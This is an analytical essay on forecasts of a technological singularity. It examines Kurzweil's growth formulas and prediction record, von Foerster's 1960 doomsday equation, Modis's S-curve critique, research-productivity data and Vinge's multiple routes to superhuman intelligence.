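Only the third column has a mathematical singularity, but for the first 90 years its values are so close to those in the second column that the two would be hard to tell apart with imperfect data.

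*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the general case in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of its current level. If the exponent is above 1, however slightly, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. With the other constants set to 1, this happens at time 1 for an exponent of 2, at time 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and at time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Below 1, as when each discovery makes the next one harder, growth is slower than exponential. With an exponent of one half, for example, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. Exponential growth is therefore the boundary case, and Kurzweil's first model produces it because he assumes that research gets neither easier nor harder as knowledge accumulates.

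In 2001 and 2005 Kurzweil claimed double exponential growth. He considered hyperbolic growth but rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". In the book's *Epilogue* he puts the universe's finite capacity at about 10^90 calculations per second. In 2024 he presents a more modest trend, with computing power per dollar since 1939 forming a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. This means ordinary exponential growth, since a double exponential would bend upwards.

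Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, and his exponential curve does not single out a date. He wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and in 2024 that society had entered the steep part in the early 2020s. But the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. If the graph starts ten doublings later and its vertical axis covers a range 1,024 times as large, the curve looks the same. People in any period can therefore draw a graph that bends sharply in their own lifetime.

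### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity at a specific date. The most famous example is a formula that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in Science in 1960, under which the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which produces an S-curve. The Illinois researchers reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, can communicate and cooperate. More people could form a stronger coalition against nature, so the growth rate might rise with the size of the population.

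They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/m), where N is the population, which gives N = K/(T − t)^m, where T is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found K = 179 billion, m = 0.99 and T = 2026.87. Because m is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the squared equation above. The 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, but the margin of error on T was ±5.5 years, far too wide to identify a particular day.

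In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time is proportional to the time left, and here it is about half the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula's population doubles every 30 years or so in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. She finds that the formula tracked the real population until the 1990s but then failed badly. It gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but the true figure is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

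The date passed without event because the feedback loop had broken decades earlier. The formula holds only if more people produce better technology and better technology makes the population grow still faster. The second link broke when parents who could afford larger families chose smaller ones. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the slowdown to the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared. He argues that technological growth had depended on population growth, so the loss of the loop cancelled a technological singularity as well as a demographic one. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without population growth. That would be a real mechanism for faster growth, but a new one, so the old population data cannot show how strong it is.

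Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to get attention, and Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) calls the paper tongue-in-cheek. The paper's last part proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by bringing the average family down to a little over two children. Family size has since fallen towards that level, mostly through parents' own decisions. The forecast therefore failed because people changed their behaviour, as its authors had hoped.

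Better data would not have prevented the mistake. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population curve with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, but extending the hyperbolic part still gives a singularity in 2030. The curve described past growth well but could not show whether the cause of that growth would last.

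One of Kurzweil's graphs has the same hyperbolic shape. In 2005 he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, which he takes as evidence of continual acceleration. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone, complex cells, came about two billion years later. The personal computer appeared roughly 30 years before the book, and the Web followed 14 years after that. In both cases the gap is about half the time left until the present, which matches von Foerster's rule if the present is the doomsday date. Under exponential acceleration, the gaps would shrink by the same factor in each decade or century, and the graph would look quite different. Taken literally, the graph implies an unlimited number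 of milestones by around 2005. Kurzweil doesn't draw that conclusion, but the graph can't support the exponential law he defends.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil dates his predictions by comparing the growth of computing power with the capacity of the human brain, since an exponential curve does not single out any date. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he estimated that a computer would need 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 to simulate every neuron and connection in detail.

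He then fitted a double exponential to the price of computing in the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

According to the formula, $1,000 buys one hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. It buys 10^16, the capacity of one human brain, in 2023. One cent buys that capacity by 2037, and $1,000 buys 10^26, the capacity of ten billion brains, by 2049.

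Kurzweil points out that these dates are not very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. Using the detailed figure of 10^19, which is a thousand times higher, moves the first date only to about 2031. The dates are much more sensitive to the growth rate. Going from one brain to ten billion takes about 33 doublings, which take 26 years under the formula because the doublings keep getting faster. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. If that rate held steady, the same 33 doublings would take 44 years, and a trend that reached one brain in 2023 would reach ten billion in 2067.

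Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 depends on software as well as hardware, which he calls "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In 2005 he expected the software to be based on the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so researchers would have effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to combine the hardware and software, which brought the date to the end of the decade.

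Kurzweil had already predicted human-level AI by 2029 in a 1999 book, and he kept that date in 2024, but by then he was citing new evidence from machines that had mastered Go and *Jeopardy!* and from large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. These systems learned mainly from text and other data, without a detailed map of the brain. If a forecast comes true by a different route than the one its author described, its success is better evidence for the author's general optimism than for the original derivation.

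For 2045 the calculation is about quantity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it from scattered pages of the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of that size.
3. One year's new computers will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together.
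4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26.

If spending stays at $10^12 a year, it will buy 10^9 computers at $1,000 each. In the mid-2040s, each will perform 10^26 calculations per second, so a year's new computers will add 10^35. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which matches the reason Kurzweil gives in *So what is the singularity?* for choosing 2045. The arithmetic is a little generous, because the formula in his appendix doesn't reach 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 until 2049.

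Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold matters more, and no trend in chip prices can determine it. On this calculation, machines match humanity's total capacity in the early 2030s, and he could have dated the Singularity to that point or waited for a trillion times that capacity. At one doubling a year, every extra factor of a thousand adds ten years, so a threshold of a million gives about 2035 and a trillion about 2055. AI Impacts concludes that the date appears to rest largely on hardware extrapolation and a guess about how much machine computation would seriously disrupt society.

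### From a hardware trend to a destiny

Kurzweil often describes the outcome as destiny, a stronger claim than a forecast. In his 2005 book, he wrote that the saturation of the universe with intelligence "is the destiny of the universe." In *celebrating*, an essay reissued for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) calls ever faster progress "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution". His graphs record what engineers have achieved and what buyers have paid for it. His claim of destiny also requires that people continue the trend and that the machines in the graphs become part of us.

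In Kurzweil's equations, the second level of exponential growth comes from spending, which rises only as long as investors, companies and governments decide to raise it. He wrote in 2001 that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such chaos should produce smooth trends. Population growth was also the smooth result of countless private decisions, and it slowed when people began to decide differently. In the anniversary essays, Kurzweil argues that technology will not go the same way because society believes too strongly in the benefits of progress to cancel it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people believe and want, and it is not part of the law of accelerating returns.

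Kurzweil expects computers to perform 10^35 calculations per second in 2045, but they could do so in data centres without being connected to anyone's brain. His prediction of a merger therefore relies on a separate forecast, that microscopic robots will enter the brain through the bloodstream, without surgery, and link brain cells to computers. The robots would still have to be safe and work in living tissue, and cheaper computing does not by itself solve those problems.

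In places Kurzweil also relies on a definition of "human". In 2005 he wrote of "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence" and added that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." If everything that descends from human design counts as human, then every advance in AI would be a merger, but so would a world in which the machines had outlived every person. Kurzweil himself thinks biological people will survive, with superhuman machines as their devoted servants. Yet he warned in 2024 that "our very survival is in question" if humanity fails to manage the new technologies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the merger is destined to happen.

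## How the acceleration forecasts have held up

Kurzweil's dates depend on exponential trends lasting into the 2040s. Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm, has argued for two decades that the trends will not last that long, because every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve.

### Exponential or S-curve

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from a rule that biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth achieved so far and to the growth still to come. This gives the logistic curve:

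X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the error is about 1 percent, too small to detect in real data. At 13 percent, it is 15 percent, which Modis thinks most people would notice.

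Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is, so Modis estimates it indirectly. He argues that a growing thing has little effect on society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, so a technology that is already transforming society can grow at most about fourteenfold more. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), an earlier review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, allowed a factor of 100 and concluded that supercomputers would never reach 10^25 calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10^50 and beyond.

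The history of computing contradicts this rule of thumb. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1990, but the number of transistors on a chip rose about two thousandfold over the next 22 years, based on the two-year doubling that Modis accepts. In 2012 he expected it to rise less than eightfold more and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor, from that year, had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, a graphics processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Blackwell is a different kind of chip, but each piece alone has more than thirty times as many transistors as Poulson.

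Kurzweil replied, in a comment printed with Modis's chapter, that Modis was attacking a thesis he did not hold. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve and that physics limits computing, but he puts the limit trillions of times above the present level. He says his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. Modis had cited car accidents, AIDS deaths and the US economy as examples of growth levelling off, and Kurzweil called them irrelevant.

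He also pointed out that better software adds to the gains from hardware. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms for a further 43,000 times.

The reply is convincing about computers, but it makes Kurzweil's law much narrower. His 2005 book includes a graph of exponential growth in the US economy. Modis refitted the data and found the growth closer to an S-curve. Kurzweil can't count economic growth as support for his law and then dismiss the economic data when growth slows.

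Kurzweil's stronger claim, that the growth rate itself keeps rising, has held up less well. Under his 2005 formula, the computing power a dollar buys should have been doubling every 11 months by 2023. He now gives a doubling time of 16 months, which is the formula's value for around 1990.

One of Modis's own forecasts also turned out too low. In 2005 he fitted a curve to internet use and concluded that the share of Americans online would level off at 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the share at around 92 percent and still rising, although they note that Modis had called his forecast notional. Kurzweil objected that the number of users is the wrong thing to measure, because any technology eventually runs out of new people to adopt it.

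The ceiling is the least reliable part of an S-curve fit. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1900 and got a ceiling of around 9 billion. He fitted another to population since the time of Christ, and it reaches 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, nearly 200 times as high. He may be right that every exponential ends, but his method doesn't show when this one will.

Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence requires. If growth levels off only after passing that level, the singularity he predicted could still happen.

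### Counting milestones

Kurzweil's evidence that change has been accelerating since long before computers comes from lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. Modis had compiled these lists for two articles of his own, and he considers them weak. Two of his fourteen lists were not independent of the rest. He had supplied all the dates for one and guessed the contents of the other. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then added a list that was the average of thirteen of the others, and cited all fifteen as independent sources.

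Even a perfect set of lists might show acceleration that never happened. People know more about recent events and consider more of them important, so milestones would cluster near the present whatever year someone drew up the list. Modis mentions an acquaintance who told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. In 2012 Modis conceded that this bias could by itself explain the exponential pattern. If it does, it also explains the S-curve he fitted to the same data.

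The exponential and the S-curve gave different forecasts. On the exponential, the next milestones after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995, fall in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and change becomes infinite less than two years later. On the S-curve, they fall in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed in an update to his original article that the first three exponential dates had passed without a milestone.

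In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as the latest milestone and dates it to 2023, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and 10 years earlier than his own. He now expects the next milestone, a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing, around 2050, and longer gaps between milestones after that.

Modis's dates do not yet show a slowdown, since the most recent gap between milestones is the shortest. By his count, 103 years passed between the industrial revolution and modern physics, 46 between modern physics and the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, another 46 before the internet, and 28 between the internet and AI. He predicts a slowdown because the bell-shaped curve he fits to the amount of change per milestone peaks at about the present.

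### Bottlenecks and innovations

Extending a curve of either shape doesn't explain why progress speeds up or slows down. Fisher and Severini propose comparing how fast innovations arrive with how fast bottlenecks do. Bottlenecks are problems that hold up further progress and become harder to solve as the world becomes more complex. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, and it grows steadily if the two keep pace. Progress runs away only if innovations grow faster, because each one makes the next easier.

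A simple model makes the condition exact. Let A be the level of technology and S the amount of research effort, and suppose that technology grows at the rate S/A^β. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as technology advances. Suppose also that better technology increases research effort, so that S = A^φ. Then:

growth rate of A = A^(φ − β)

As in Moravec's equations, the outcome depends on one exponent. Growth runs away only if φ is larger than β, meaning technology must add to research effort faster than it uses up the easy discoveries.

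In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how quickly discoveries get harder to make. They calculated research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, for several industries and for the whole US economy. To do this, they divided the growth rate by the effective number of researchers (research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker). They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in agriculture and medical research. Across the economy, Fisher and Severini report, it has been halving about every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

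This finding is compatible with Kurzweil's graphs, which show what the industry achieved but not how many people it took. However, the finding weakens his explanation that computers speed up progress by helping to design better computers, because chip design still needed far more people even though designers had better computers every year.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing takes over more of production and growth accelerates. If it doesn't, spending shifts to whatever computers cannot do, and those slower activities limit overall growth. Nordhaus then checked economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners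 of capital. Capital's share had risen somewhat, but productivity growth was not accelerating, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the spread of large language models, so they show that decades of cheaper computing had not been enough to accelerate growth, but they cannot show what machines that do research will add.

### The AI results of 2026

Such machines now exist, at least in mathematics. The 722 papers that OpenAI posted in October are the strongest evidence yet for the first step of the merger argument. In the model, AI adds to S without the need to train more mathematicians.

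Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that AI trained on human behaviour may only reproduce it. A model that solves mathematical problems no person had solved does more than that. But Acemoglu's argument was mainly about work such as management, where nobody can say clearly what a good result is, and it still has some force there. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and they need no laboratory, patients or building permits. Mathematics is therefore one of the fields where we would expect AI to meet the fewest bottlenecks, so fast progress there is weaker evidence about fields with more of them.

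Even in mathematics, a new bottleneck has appeared, because people cannot absorb the proofs as fast as the model writes them. This matters less if AI can build on its own proofs, since progress can then continue while human readers fall behind. That would be real acceleration, and it would fit Vinge's description of a singularity better than Kurzweil's, because humans would not have merged with machines.

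One year's results cannot establish the long-run growth rate, because a new technology can raise output sharply, after which output grows at its old pace from the higher level. Showing that φ is larger than β would require evidence that AI's discoveries make AI research itself faster, and keep doing so as the remaining problems get harder.

### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil has published dated predictions for decades, so other people can check them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years, and scores for the accuracy of its predictions vary widely.

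| Scored by | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The January figures come from a message Kurzweil sent to a blogger, and the October ones come from his *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a few years. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes the exercise in which the first two groups of volunteers took part. Members of all three groups rated predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. About half of the third group's verdicts were plain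 "false". The percentages for volunteers are shares of their verdicts, since they often disagreed about the same prediction.

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the others comes from how he interprets his own predictions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie examined his 2005 prediction that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If smartphones and tablets fulfill it, as Kurzweil could argue, the prediction was already true when he made it, because many such devices were on sale in 2005. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying he had never claimed they would be common. He had claimed that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were at a time when, according to Rennie, they were a niche product.

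In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, using a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited as proof of 86 percent accuracy. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, which Caplan achieved mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. A percentage alone is weak evidence of skill, because anyone can raise it by predicting the obvious. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but he called Kurzweil's self-assessment very poor.

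In 2020, a reader commenting on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had held up far better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps had arrived, if a few years late, but there was no sign of chips made of carbon nanotubes. The 34 volunteers who scored his predictions for 2019 were unanimous on only five, which they all marked false. These five concerned virtual reality good enough to imitate another person's presence or touch.

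Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast date is 2029, for AI, the area where his forecasts have been most accurate. He has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will be able to pass as human by then. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him as saying that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He could win the bet with a machine that only converses, but the larger claim, taken literally, includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

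Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI used to look early. In 2014 Bostrom concluded from surveys of experts that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, and possibly much sooner. Fisher and Severini warn that people who answer such surveys tend to be those who already take the idea seriously. By 2026 Musk and Altman were saying that the singularity had begun, which makes Kurzweil's date look almost cautious, though both men run companies that sell AI. That same year, Modis saw AI as the last stretch of rapid progress before a slowdown. These forecasts are about different events, so a person could consistently accept both Kurzweil's date for AI and Modis's slowdown afterwards.

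### Why bodies and brains are different

The merger needs advances in medicine as well as computing. Kurzweil argues that medicine has become an information technology and therefore now follows his law. He points to the sequencing of the human genome, where the amount of data doubled and the cost halved every year.

Life expectancy is the clearest test of the acceleration forecasts. In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year within ten years. Someone whose remaining life expectancy rises by more than a year annually never gets closer to death, at least on average. But according to Luu, life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, 14 years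 after the forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 17 years, from 2012 to 2029.

Kurzweil's explanation of his law suggests why it fails in medicine. He writes that information technologies can keep improving because the resources needed to compute or store a bit are "vanishingly small". Engineers made computers faster and cheaper largely by shrinking their parts, and they could replace one design with another. Doctors have to work with the body as it is. They can't make a patient's cells a thousand times smaller, and they can't replace the brain's design while keeping the same person alive.

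Testing on people also takes time that computing cannot remove. Suppose a treatment takes four years to design and eight to test on patients. If AI cuts the design stage to a day, the whole process still takes about eight years instead of twelve, and another thousandfold increase in computing power would barely shorten it further. Kurzweil expects simulations to take over much of the testing, and where they are accurate they could save years. But researchers must first compare the simulations with real bodies, and that comparison is slow for slow effects such as ageing.

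Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for human-level AI since 1999, but his date for connecting brains to machines has moved later. In 2002 he expected that by 2029 billions of microscopic robots would be inside people's brains, communicating directly with their neurons. Surgeons can now implant devices that read signals from the brain, but not robots of that kind. In his 2024 book, he expects people to start connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, he expects that rebuilding bodies and brains molecule by molecule will take another decade or two.

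## The argument that many technologies lead to one outcome

The second step of the merger argument is that a delay in one technology, such as the delay in connecting brains to computers, hardly matters because several others could also lead to greater-than-human intelligence. This reasoning works only if the technologies can succeed or fail independently, and it supports the claim of a merger only if they all lead to the same outcome.

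### Vinge's four routes

Vinge set out the argument in a 1993 essay, whose magazine version is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He thought technology was about to create greater-than-human intelligence, and he named four ways it might happen:

- *AI*: researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- *Networks*: a large computer network and its users "wake up" together as a superhuman intelligence.
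- *Interfaces*: the link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- *Biology*: biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vernor Vinge called the existence of several routes "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Later lists divide the routes differently. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) put interfaces and biology under one heading and added a new route, systems of many small distributed devices. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has five routes: AI, whole brain emulation (uploading), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom also concludes that having several paths makes the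 arrival of superintelligence more likely. But the number of routes depends partly on how a writer groups them. Splitting AI into five kinds of program, for example, would add four routes without making superintelligence any more likely.

### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, which in 1993 meant mainly networks and interfaces, was probably "a much easier road" than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Engineers could start from people as they are, whereas AI researchers would have to find out what people are and then build machines that reproduce all of it. He cited precedents from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms drive much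 of evolution.

His proposed projects began with ordinary software. Programs could display a difficult search problem so that a person could guide the computer by intuition, and office networks could make a group more capable than its members. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all.

Direct links to the brain were harder, and the difficulty rose with the data rate. Vinge thought a link carrying 100 bits per second was feasible, because the brain could learn to use it even if surgeons did not select the exact neurons. It would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. Vinge suggested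 that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

The route that starts out easy therefore becomes difficult as it approaches a merger. Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the next instalment of the discussion guide, gives his reasons: implants carry serious health risks, the senses already take in information in a way that is hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Even if an implant delivered information much faster, a person would still have to think about it at the usual speed.

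Building AI also turned out not to require a full account of what people are. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes language models as trained on "the accumulated output of human social cognition". AI researchers could therefore build on existing human abilities too, without surgery.

### How much extra routes add to the probability

Suppose each of Vinge's four routes has a 30 percent chance of success, and that the failure of one says nothing about the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so:

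chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent

Now suppose that all four depend on one condition, which has a 50 percent chance of holding. If it holds, each route has a 60 percent chance. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the combined figure is much lower:

chance that at least one succeeds = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 49 percent

With ten routes instead of four, the first figure rises to 97 percent, but the second can't exceed 50 percent however many routes are added, because they all depend on the shared condition.

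Vinge's routes fall between these two cases. He wrote that the first three depend on better computer hardware. If those three share the 50 percent condition and biology succeeds or fails separately, the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 63 percent. But biology also depends partly on computing. *SRG 4* mentions a very rough estimate by the physicist Stephen Hsu that researchers would need a million samples to work out how genes affect intelligence, and nobody could analyse that much data without computers.

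In 1993 the hardware condition was very uncertain. Vinge described a workshop held the year before, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons were more powerful than this estimate assumed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. In 2005 he suggested that several routes could also fail together if the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

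A shared condition can also help the argument, because finding that it holds raises the chance of every route at once. In the example, the combined figure goes from 49 to 97 percent. The AI results of 2026 are evidence that such a condition holds, because they show that existing computers are powerful enough for some very demanding intellectual work. But they also make the number of routes less important, since someone who now expects superhuman intelligence can point to progress on one route and needs the others mainly in case that one fails.

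### Technologies that need one another

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report sponsored by the US government, used "convergence" in a different sense. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were combining into a single enterprise that could improve human bodies and minds, and they expected a new renaissance in science. Many American nanotechnology researchers welcomed the programme, but it drew much criticism abroad.

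Vinge's routes are alternatives, so only one has to succeed. The four fields in the 2002 report are meant to be combined, and a device that needs all of them can fail if any one does. Suppose a brain implant requires a breakthrough in each field, and each breakthrough has an independent 70 percent chance. The chance of getting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. If any one breakthrough were enough, the chance of success would be over 99 percent. A writer who lists several fast-moving sciences and concludes that a merger is almost certain may be assuming that one success is enough when several are needed.

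Kurzweil's version has this problem. According to a 2014 review in h+ Magazine, he sees genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he includes AI, as overlapping revolutions. His merger depends on nanotechnology, because microscopic robots are supposed to connect the brain to the cloud. The reviewer points out that Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise nanotechnology, regards it as a way of manufacturing with atomic precision and discourages people from expecting robots that swim through the body any time soon. If Drexler is right, Kurzweil's merger will be delayed no matter how much AI and genetics advance.

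### Inventions that several people make at once

Even if no single route is certain, there may be a general reason to expect every possible technology to arrive. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, makes this argument in *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*. His evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. During the Second World War, six teams working in secrecy each found a formula needed to build an atomic bomb. Kelly concludes that if one inventor had died young, another would have done the same work.

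Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases of parallel discovery. The counts of discoveries made by two, three or more people followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that it hardly matters who the inventor is. But a Poisson distribution also predicts that some possible discoveries will have no discoverer. The share with none is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, if the average is one discoverer each, and still 5 percent if the average is three. Historians cannot list inventions that nobody made, so the evidence leaves out the cases that would count against inevitability. More time and more researchers would raise the average and shrink the missing share, which supports the weaker claim that most possible inventions arrive eventually.

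Kelly also limits his claim to the general form of an invention, and doesn't think its details are inevitable. He thinks the electric bulb had to be invented, but not necessarily with a coil of tungsten. The details can matter a great deal. Of the six teams that found the bomb formula, only two used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb.

In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". A technology is inevitable in the weak sense if someone will eventually build one working example, and in the strong sense if it will dominate its field whatever billions of people choose. His example is the picture phone, which an artist sketched in 1878 and the German post office demonstrated in working form in 1938. AT&T later sold a version that never had more than about 500 subscribers. Video calls have since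 become routine, which fits Kelly's suspicion that the idea was only too early, but for most of a century the picture phone was inevitable only in the weak sense.

Kelly applies the distinction to controlling machines by thought, a technology close to the merger. He expects people to control some machines this way, but says they can choose whether to use it on their phones every day. The claim that humans must merge with machines requires inevitability in the strong sense, and Kelly's evidence mostly supports the weak one. He also admits that nobody can prove inevitability from one run of history. A review in American Scientist mentions a partial answer, that ancient societies far apart developed similar technologies in parallel. Those societies provide a few extra runs of early history, but none of these runs extends to computers.

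Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular inventions, and it applies only if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Bostrom argues that an important capability would arrive even if neglected, because researchers may reach it indirectly or general progress may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If he is right, brain interfaces will be developed even if nearly all the money goes to AI.

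The conjecture applies only if research continues until the work is finished, which could take much longer than the decades Kurzweil has in mind. A war that destroyed industrial society, or a stable world government that ended research, would prevent the technology from being developed without disproving the conjecture. Under the conjecture, the order in which capabilities arrive doesn't affect which ones are eventually obtained, but Bostrom says it may well affect what happens as a result.

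### Where the routes end

Kelly's evidence shows many inventors arriving at the same invention, but the merger argument requires many different inventions to lead to the same outcome. Vinge's four inventions do so only if that outcome is described broadly, for example as "greater-than-human intelligence".

| Route | What becomes superhumanly intelligent | Includes a human? | Includes a machine? |
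|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A computer | No | Yes |
| Networks | A system of people and computers | Yes, as members | Yes |
| Interfaces | A person joined to a computer | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | A biological person | Yes | No |
| Uploading (on Bostrom's list) | Software that reproduces a human brain | Disputed | Yes |

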